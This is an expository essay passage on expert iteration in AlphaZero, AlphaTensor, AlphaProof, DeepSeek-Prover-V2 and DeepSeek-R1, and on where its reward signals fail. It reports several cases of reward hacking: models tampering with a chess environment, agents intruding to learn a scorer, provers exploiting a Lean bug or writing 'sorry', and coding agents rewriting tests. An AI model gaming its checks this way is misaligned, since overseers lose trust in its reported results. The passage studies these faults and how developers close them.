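OpenAI's o1-preview tried to interfere with the game in about 37% of runs and won by doing so in about 6%. DeepSeek-R1 tried in about 11%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers told them that ordinary play would not work. These models are now old, and the tests used one set of instructions, so the rates are a poor guide to what current models would do.

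The rules of chess had not changed, but a player with access to the computer could alter the record of the game as well as the position on the board. Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 survey of reward hacking, classify this as environment-level exploitation, which acts on the tools, tests, logs or observations people use to judge a system and doesn't require a flaw in the score itself. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents which had broken into the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked.

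### Interface or learner

AlphaZero's good safety record may come from its interface rather than from the learner. The language-model experiment alone can't establish this, because it changed both the interface and the learner. Unlike AlphaZero, language models learn about files and operating systems from text. The researchers also did not train the models on this chess task, so any tendency to interfere came from earlier training.

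Suppose AlphaZero's chess software offered an extra move that immediately recorded a win for whoever chose it, while every other move led to an even position. If the network gave the extra move a probability of 1%, training would raise that probability to 99.6%, as it did for the winning move in the earlier ten-round example.

The training procedure increases the probability of any move that leads to recorded wins, whether the wins come from checkmate or from a defect in the software. AlphaZero therefore has no learned tendency to avoid an illegitimate win, but its interface gives it no way to get one.

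The claim is less convincing for systems with wider access. The language models in the Palisade experiment all had the same opportunity to tamper with the game, but they did so at considerably different rates. Once the interface permits tampering, the learner's training and instructions affect whether it happens. If the software had accepted only legal chess moves, these models could not have tampered with the game, whatever they had learned before.

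### Faults within the rules

Restricting the player to ordinary actions does not guarantee a sensible game. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train networks to play eight Atari games. Each round, the strategy made 798 slightly altered copies of a network, played a game with each and combined the best ones. The networks took the screen as input and output joystick actions, with no access to the emulator's memory or the score counter.

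In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. One trained network found a bug that let it keep collecting points without advancing to the next round. It averaged 263,242 points over 30 test games, while the networks from the two other training runs averaged about 16,700 and 5,100. Its scores were still low in 22 of those games, so the other eight must have averaged close to a million points each.

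This case satisfies all four conditions for closed rules. The joystick has a fixed set of actions, the emulator calculates their consequences, the network can't change how the game is scored, and nothing outside the game changes. The bug was part of the rules as the software implemented them. Closed rules prevent a player from tampering with the objective, but not from exploiting the programmers' mistakes. Rules can be closed and still not express what people want, as in the earlier example of a chess program that scores stalemate as a win.

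Other bugs lower the reward for good play. The score in Montezuma's Revenge resets when it passes one million, and the standard Atari software recorded this as a reward of minus one million. According to *First return, then explore* (2020), no earlier program had scored nearly enough to trigger the bug. After the researchers fixed it, their program substantially beat the human record of 1.2 million.

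*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports the same fault in Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender. In Asterix, a program's recorded scores rose to about a million and then collapsed to apparently random values, although it was playing almost perfectly. A weaker program could therefore have received a higher score.

In one case described by Lehman and colleagues, a researcher evolved controllers to slow aircraft gently as they landed on a carrier. Some controllers produced forces so large that the simulator sometimes recorded them as zero, so what would have been a violent landing received a perfect score. The researcher had expected a difficult problem and became suspicious when nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately.

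Optimization exposed all these faults. A scoring program can work correctly for every player it has scored and still fail for a much stronger one, so tests with ordinary players are limited evidence that the program is safe to optimize against. The problem is greater in software with many possible states. While building the video game NERO, its developers found that the evolving robots could walk up vertical walls because of a little-known bug in the game engine.

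### Could self-play exploit a bug in the rules?

Self-play should be particularly good at finding such faults, because when a bug helps one side win, training pushes the other side to exploit it too. The training software might not detect the error, since the two sides' scores would still add up to zero.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams through self-play to compete at hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. The teams learned to use boxes and ramps, but they also exploited faults in the simulated physics. For example, some hiders pushed ramps out of the play area so that the seekers could not use them. Zero-sum scoring did not prevent this, because the exploit helped one team against the other.

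No comparable case appears in the published accounts of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero or KataGo. The passing attack on KataGo comes closest, but there the software applied its scoring rules correctly.

One likely reason is that the rules are short. A programmer can write the rules of Go or chess in little code and test it on positions where people already know how the rules apply. An Atari game or physics simulator has far more code and many interactions that nobody planned. Centuries of competitive play have also given people time to notice and settle ambiguous cases in the rules of chess and Go.

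Matches under other rules or against outside programs, such as AlphaGo Zero's evaluation games and AlphaZero's match with Stockfish, provide another check for bugs in the training software. A program whose strength depended on a bug found only in that software should have done badly in them. These matches would not reveal a bug that both versions of the rules shared, and they could easily fail to reveal one that affected very few games.

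A developer who looked only at ratings might also miss a subtle bug, as with the miscoded stalemate rule. The extra move that wins at once would soon end every game on the first turn, which anyone who looked at the games would notice. But if the scoring software miscounted a rare arrangement of stones in favour of the player who built it, ratings could keep rising as later versions got better at building it. To find the fault, someone would have to read the games or score them with independently written software.

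## The same training loop applied to proofs, algorithms and code

Board games have several features that help expert iteration: exact results, an opponent of the right strength, a perfect simulator and a player that can only make moves. Other domains have only some of these features, so they are a better guide to which ones the training loop needs.

Paul Christiano pointed out that expert iteration does not depend on self-play. The first programs to use it happened to play board games, but MuZero trains in much the same way on Atari games, where it has no opponent.

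In the table, "matched difficulty" means that the learner keeps getting problems it can solve only some of the time. "Exact simulation" means that a search can work out the consequences of an action without error.

| Domain | Exact result | Matched difficulty | Exact simulation | Closed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go and chess | Yes | From self-play | Yes | Yes |
| Atari games | Yes, as programmed | No special source | Not in MuZero's search | Yes |
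| Matrix multiplication | Yes | Partly, from artificial problems | Yes | Yes |
| Formal proofs | Yes, for the formal statement | If developers supply it | Yes | Mostly |
| Code scored by tests | Only for the tested cases | If developers supply it | Yes, by running the code | Often not |
| Answers scored by a reward model | No | If developers supply it | No | Depends on the tools |

MuZero showed that search can work without an exact simulator. Proofs, algorithms and code involve no opponent, so applying the training loop to them tests whether it can also work without self-play.

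### Matrix multiplication as a one-player game

Multiplying two 2×2 matrices (square tables of numbers) in the usual way takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven but needs more additions. The saving grows with the size of the matrices, because one can treat a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks and use Strassen's method at both levels. This takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

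*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for these algorithms into a one-player game and trained AlphaTensor, a program based on AlphaZero, to play it.

The game starts from a tensor, here a three-dimensional array of zeros and ones that records which products of entries contribute to each entry of the answer. In each move, the player chooses three lists of small whole numbers, u, v and w. The first two lists specify which combinations of entries to multiply, and the third specifies where the product goes in the answer. The software then updates the tensor S:

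new S = S − u ⊗ v ⊗ w

Here ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the others. If the tensor reaches zero after R moves, those moves form a method with R multiplications that is provably correct for all matrices of that size, so nobody has to test it on examples.

The player loses one point for each move. If it runs out of moves before the tensor reaches zero, it also loses points equal to an upper bound on the number of moves still needed. With a limit of ten moves and at most three still needed, the score would be −13.

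This score partly replaces an opponent because a solution in 50 moves scores better than one in 51. A chess program that wins every game learns little from another win, but this program can keep trying to improve on its own record until it reaches the minimum number of moves, which nobody knows even for 3×3 matrices.

A good score is hard to reach at first, however, so Fawzi and colleagues also trained the network on easier problems with known solutions. They combined random lists into a tensor and trained the network to recover the lists. Combining lists is easier than recovering them, so they could produce as many solved examples as they wanted. Training on both these examples and the real problem worked much better than training on either alone, even though the random tensors had different properties from the real ones.

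They also added variety by rewriting the real problem in an equivalent mathematical form at the start of each game. The same network trained on many matrix sizes, up to 5×5, and what it learned on one size helped it with others.

AlphaTensor's game usually has more than 10^12 possible moves, too many for the network to give each one a probability, so AlphaTensor samples a few moves from the network and searches among those. The training loop evidently works even when there are too many moves to examine them all.

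AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in 50 years. The method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. Fawzi and colleagues also combined the methods AlphaTensor found to improve on the best known results for more than 70 larger matrix sizes.

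The number of multiplications can be counted exactly but is only a proxy for speed, because additions and moving data also take time. Fawzi and colleagues therefore ran a separate version that optimized measured running time on particular hardware. It found methods that multiplied large matrices faster than human-designed methods did on the same hardware.

### Formal proofs without an opponent

Mathematicians can write statements and proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. They usually build a proof from tactics, which are short commands that transform what remains to be proved, for example by simplifying an equation or splitting a goal in two. A small core program called the kernel checks the finished proof.

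Formal theorem proving resembles a game with an exact result, but the prover has no opponent. If a statement is too hard, every attempt fails and the program gets no signal about which attempts were better. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) argue that self-play is useful mainly because it provides a curriculum without human help. They propose replacing it with a large collection of statements of varied difficulty, without proofs.

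In each round, their program searched for proofs of these statements. At each step, a language model suggested eight tactics, and the search continued from the goals that the model predicted would have the shortest proofs. The successful proofs became training data for the next round. A search that failed completely added nothing to that data, whereas a lost game of Go still gives the network targets for every move.

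The clearest test used 5,600 computer-generated inequalities, each combining well-known results to a depth between 0 and 6, with 800 at each depth. The program started with sample proofs only at depth 1. After several rounds, expert iteration had proved six of the depth-6 inequalities, while repeated search with a model that was never retrained had proved none.

Six out of 800 is a small success rate, but the comparison shows that retraining made some problems solvable that extra search did not. In each round, the model proved slightly harder statements, and training on those proofs helped it prove even harder ones.

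The training helped less on other problems. Polu and colleagues tested the program on miniF2F, a set of school-level competition problems written in Lean. With one attempt per problem on the test set, it solved 25.9% before expert iteration and 27.2% after training on statements from Lean's mathematical library. Adding the inequalities and 327 hand-translated exercises raised this to 29.6%. With 64 attempts per problem, the figures were 33.6%, 35.2% and 36.6%. The program proved only 100 of the 327 exercises during training, so many were probably too hard to help much.

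### AlphaProof's 80 million problems

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses the same idea on a much larger scale. In Go, self-play can reach every position from the empty board. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that mathematics has no such starting point. They therefore used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, usually in several versions, which produced about 80 million formal statements.

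A program called the matchmaker chooses which problems AlphaProof works on. It favours new problems and those that AlphaProof has solved in only some recent attempts. It gives lower priority to problems that AlphaProof always solves or keeps failing to solve. Problems with mixed results provide the most information, as evenly matched games do in self-play. The matchmaker also allows more search after each failure, up to a limit.

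For every attempt, the matchmaker picks at random whether AlphaProof should prove or disprove the statement. This helps with mistranslated problems, many of which are false. Before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the translation system correctly translated 60% of 50 representative IMO problems on its first try, but only a third of those in combinatorics. A mistranslated statement is still a valid exercise in Lean, so these errors do little harm when the aim is to become good at proving things in general.

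Producing the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's processor for machine learning), compared with about 80,000 for the main training loop. The problems take the place of an opponent in Go, where self-play provides an endless supply of suitable positions without extra computation.

AlphaProof adapts AlphaZero's search to proofs. If a tactic splits a goal into several parts, all of them need a proof, so the search concentrates on the part that looks hardest. Lean calculates the exact result of every tactic, and the search can return to any earlier step until it finds a proof or uses up its budget.

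For each of the hardest problems, a language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, including simplifications, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof then repeats its training on these variants together with the original problem. The table shows the share of problems it solved with different amounts of computation per problem.

| Method | Computation per problem | Past IMO problems, excluding geometry | Putnam problems |
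|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Putnam is an undergraduate mathematics competition. Training on variants clearly helped, but 50 TPU-days is 100 times the computation of 12 TPU-hours, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from the variants and how much from the extra computation.

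At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, after training for two to three days on variants of each. One was the hardest problem in the competition, which only five human contestants solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 out of 42 points, one point below a gold medal. Experts translated the problems by hand because the goal was to solve those particular problems, and a mistranslation could have changed them.

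AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. In the 500-TPU-day runs on past IMO problems, it solved 75.7% in number theory and 20.3% in combinatorics. Its translation system was least accurate in combinatorics, so poorly translated training problems may be part of the reason. The subject may also be harder for it.

### Replacing tree search with many attempts

Expert iteration needs some way to produce better solutions than the network's typical attempt, but this does not have to be a tree search. A program can write many complete proofs, check them all and train on those that pass. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability

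1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is about 28%. The checker allows a rare success to be used as a training example, but if p is zero, more attempts won't help. The method therefore depends even more on having problems of suitable difficulty.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses this form of expert iteration. In each round, the best model so far attempts the problems left unsolved in earlier rounds, and the proofs that Lean accepts go into the training data. To create easier problems, a large general-purpose language model breaks a difficult theorem into a series of smaller claims. A smaller model with 7 billion adjustable weights tries to prove each one. If it proves them all, software joins their proofs into a proof of the original theorem. The smaller claims also become training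 problems.

A final stage uses reinforcement learning. In each round, the model writes 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems. A proof gets a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise, and training makes the model more likely to produce proofs that scored better than others for the same theorem. If all 32 succeed or all 32 fail, the comparison provides no information, so Ren and colleagues chose theorems that were challenging but that the model could sometimes prove.

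The largest version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion weights, solved 88.9% of the miniF2F test problems with 8,192 attempts per problem and 82.4% with 32. It also solved 49 of 658 Putnam problems. AlphaProof did much better on the Putnam problems it was tested on, where Hubert and colleagues report a 5.3% success rate for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. But the two systems differ in their training problems, computation and use of search, so the comparison doesn't show that tree search caused AlphaProof's higher score.

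### Loopholes in the proof checker

A Lean proof that the kernel has checked is as close to an exact result as mathematics offers. But training usually rewards a model based on what Lean reports, and the kernel is only part of the software that produces this report.

Lean's apply? tactic searches the library for results that might help someone writing a proof. It doesn't complete the proof, so any proof that still contains it is unfinished. Before version 4.20.0, a bug could suppress the usual warning, and Lean then reported success for a theorem the kernel had never properly checked.

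Ren and colleagues used version 4.9.0. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) report in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on the bug. One was for a miniF2F problem, and two were the 7-billion-weight model's solutions to Putnam problems. *Prover Agent* (2025) notes that the second version of the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 paper gives results with the bug fixed.

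Training may have taught the smaller model to exploit the bug. It did better than the 671-billion-weight model on some problems involving cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, including infinite ones. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that only the smaller model had learned to use `apply?` in this way. This would be reward hacking, since the model would have received full marks for unfinished proofs. But three known proofs can't show how often the model used the bug during training.

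*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) gives a convincing-looking example of such a proof. The 7-billion-weight model wrote what appeared to be a normal proof by induction, with a base case and an inductive step. For the inductive step, it tried ordinary tactics and then fell back on `apply?` when they failed. Lean accepted the proof, but it no longer compiled once the researchers removed the fallback.

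DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also sometimes openly skips the proof. In an example from *FATE* (2025), a set of algebra problems in Lean, it replaced an entire proof with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and described this as "admittedly cheating". Lean normally warns about this placeholder, so a checker that looks for the warning can easily reject the answer.

Other weaknesses come from features that work as intended. Lean's native_decide tactic proves a claim by running compiled code, so the proof is only as reliable as the compiler. Known compiler bugs have made it possible to prove false statements. A problem file may also list the theorem as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, and the model can then "prove" the theorem by citing the axiom.

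Developers can close most of these gaps. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using corrected versions of Lean, listing the axioms behind every proof, and applying the strictest available checks during training as well as testing. AlphaProof's developers ran each finished proof through Lean again in a separate step and allowed only Lean's three standard axioms. *Magenta* (2026), a system that combines a language model's reasoning with Lean, fixes the theorem statement in advance. An attempt fails if it changes the statement or uses a forbidden command.

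These loopholes are easier to fix than errors in a reward model. The `apply?` bug was a specific software fault, and correcting it removed the problem for every theorem. A reward model's errors are spread across a vast range of possible answers, and correcting one often leaves others in place.

### Statements that don't mean what people intended

Even if Lean checks proofs perfectly, it can verify only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the original problem.

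Lean's conventions make some errors easy to miss. For natural numbers, which exclude negatives, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. The claim that a − b + b = a is true of integers but false of natural numbers in Lean, because 2 − 3 + 3 gives 3. Lean also defines division by zero as zero. Someone who picks the wrong type of number or forgets to exclude zero can make a true theorem false or a hard problem trivial.

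Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such errors in 13 versions of five widely used sets of Lean problems. Their software flagged 4,833 possible faults in about 10,000 problems. Lean could confirm 398 of them, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that the assumptions were contradictory. Many of the other warnings may be harmless, and the same problem can appear in several versions. Half of the confirmed faults were axioms or placeholders in ProverBench, a collection released with DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

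The errors can lower or raise a program's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two models on 20 problems with confirmed faults that made them impossible to prove, and neither model solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. Other errors weaken a statement and make the problem easier. When such statements were repaired in a set of university-level problems, the tested provers' success rates fell.

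In a well-known case, a system called Aristotle solved a formal version of Problem 124 from a collection of open questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. This version was weaker than the question Erdős had intended, but nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Polu and colleagues acknowledge that one of the two IMO problems their program solved was also a much weaker version of the original.

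The chess program that scored stalemate as a win had the same kind of fault, but the fault can occur in many more places in formal mathematics. A programmer has to write and check the rules of chess only once. The rules of logic are also fixed, but every new problem needs its own formal statement, and AlphaProof's training set has 80 million of these statements.

An incorrect translation of an Erdős problem can still teach a general prover valid reasoning. Mistranslation becomes a problem when people rely on a particular proof to answer the original question, or when the translated problems are so easy that the model learns little from them. A surprisingly short proof is a good reason to reread the translated statement.

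### Unit tests as a training signal

Programs also seem well suited to this training loop, since a computer can run them and compare the output with the correct one. Developers usually do this with unit tests, each of which runs part of a program on a chosen input and checks the result. These checks are exact for the inputs tested but provide no direct evidence about any others.

Suppose a function takes two whole numbers from 0 to 999, which gives a million possible pairs. Twenty tests cover 0.002% of them. A program that stores the 20 expected answers and returns zero for everything else passes every test. If the reward depends only on the tests, that program gets the same reward as a correct one. A proof checker would not accept 20 examples as a proof of a theorem about all million pairs.

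Hiding tests from the model makes this trick harder, and adding varied tests makes it less rewarding. But the tests still stand in for a description of what the program should do, and people often want things that are hard to test, such as code that others can read and maintain.

Wang and colleagues similarly note in their 2026 survey of reward hacking that, on tasks with a checkable final answer, a model that guesses correctly and invents an explanation gets the same reward as one that reasons its way to the answer. The survey also lists cases in which coding agents rewrite the tests.

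As well as accepting bad programs, tests can be so strict that they reject good ones. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 real programming tasks. It examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The sample was not random, so this fault is probably less common in the remaining tasks. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

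If developers used such tests for training, some correct programs would receive a reward of 0. The model would then learn to guess requirements that the task never specified, such as the exact wording of an error message.

The definition of success can greatly change a model's measured performance. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's June 2026 estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust. In training, a score that counted successful cheating as success would reinforce the cheating.

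The problem is therefore larger in programming than in formal proofs, where cheating usually requires a fault in the software or the problem statement. A coding model can often score well by passing incomplete tests or, if it has wide enough access, by acting outside the task.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 dropped tree search

DeepSeek-R1 is a language model that learned to solve mathematics and programming problems by writing out long chains of reasoning. Its developers first trained a version called R1-Zero, using simple rules to set the reward. Software compared the model's final answer with a known one or ran its code, and also checked that the response had the right format.

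Checking only the final answer is a much looser test than checking a formal proof. In one comparison by Ren and colleagues, an ordinary language model correctly answered 8 of 15 recent competition problems when its most common answer from several attempts was used. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was given the answers and proved 6 of them correct in Lean. The two tasks are different, but a model can reach a correct final answer without a complete proof.

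The developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning. Early on, they tried a process reward model, which scores each step instead of only the answer, but abandoned it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reviews the project's decisions, reports that it was hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds that a learned process reward inevitably led to reward hacking, and that retraining the reward model took extra resources and complicated the training.

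According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated since, they added learned reward models in a later stage for helpfulness and safety, which have no simple automatic check. Reasoning tasks kept their rule-based rewards.

The developers also tried Monte Carlo tree search, inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero. They had the model divide its answer into reasoning steps and used a value model to guide the search through them. The search could improve answers if the value model was already good. But training a value model to judge partial answers was difficult, so they could not reproduce AlphaZero's cycle of improvement.

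A comparison with AlphaProof suggests why. After each tactic, Lean computes exactly what remains to be proved, and the search can discard invalid tactics and merge routes that lead to the same position. AlphaProof also estimates the number of steps left, and every completed proof supplies correct examples for training that estimate. But no software can calculate exactly what a paragraph of ordinary reasoning has established. A mistake can look like progress until the final answer turns out to be wrong, and even a correct answer may come after a faulty step.

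Text also offers far more continuations than a Go position. AlphaTensor and AlphaProof handled large numbers of options by sampling a few promising actions, so the number of continuations alone is unlikely to explain why DeepSeek-R1's search failed. Unlike it, both programs had exact simulation and a clear measure of remaining work.

The failed attempt came early in the project, and the developers present it as an unsolved difficulty rather than proof that the approach can't work. DeepSeek-R1 became strong by writing many complete answers and reinforcing the better ones. It seems that repeated training can work without tree search when the final answer can be checked, but that tree search is hard to use without a reliable way to evaluate partial progress.

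### Language models that set their own problems

Collections of problems eventually run out or become too easy. Several projects have therefore had a language model create problems as well as solve them, to try to restore the curriculum that self-play provides in Go. According to Ren and colleagues, Dong and Ma developed a version for formal proofs that generates new conjectures closely related to existing theorems and easy enough for the prover to prove some of them.

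Absolute Zero, a 2025 method, applies the idea to short computer programs. One language model proposes a task, such as predicting a program's output or finding an input that produces a given output, and then tries to solve it. Running the program provides the correct answer, so the model doesn't need human examples of the tasks.

The model also gets a reward for proposing good tasks. If it solves a proposed task in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward is 1 − s, except that tasks it never solves get zero. A task solved half the time earns 0.5, one solved 10% of the time earns 0.9, and one solved every time earns zero. Without the exception, the model could get the highest reward by proposing tasks it never solves.

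This reward adjusts the difficulty of tasks to the solver, as self-play adjusts the opponent's strength to the player's, but it doesn't depend on whether a task is worth solving. A long, tedious calculation may earn as much as one that requires a new idea. In Go, an opponent's difficult move matters because it helps to win the game, whereas a model that writes programs has no such outside goal, and the exact answers guarantee only that its solutions are correct.

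SPIRAL, another method from 2025, is closer to ordinary self-play. Language models play simple zero-sum games, including tic-tac-toe and a small version of poker, against continually updated copies of themselves. This training reportedly also improved their performance on mathematics problems, although the games contain little mathematics. The game results are exact, but they are only a proxy for mathematical ability, so further improvement at poker may not keep helping with mathematics.

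Both methods start from language models trained on a huge amount of human text, unlike AlphaZero, which began with random moves. Some of the improvement may come from bringing out skills the model already had. Testing the models on new problems can show whether they have improved, but separating new skills from existing ones would require comparing the trained and original models over many attempts at each problem, as Polu and colleagues did with their inequalities.
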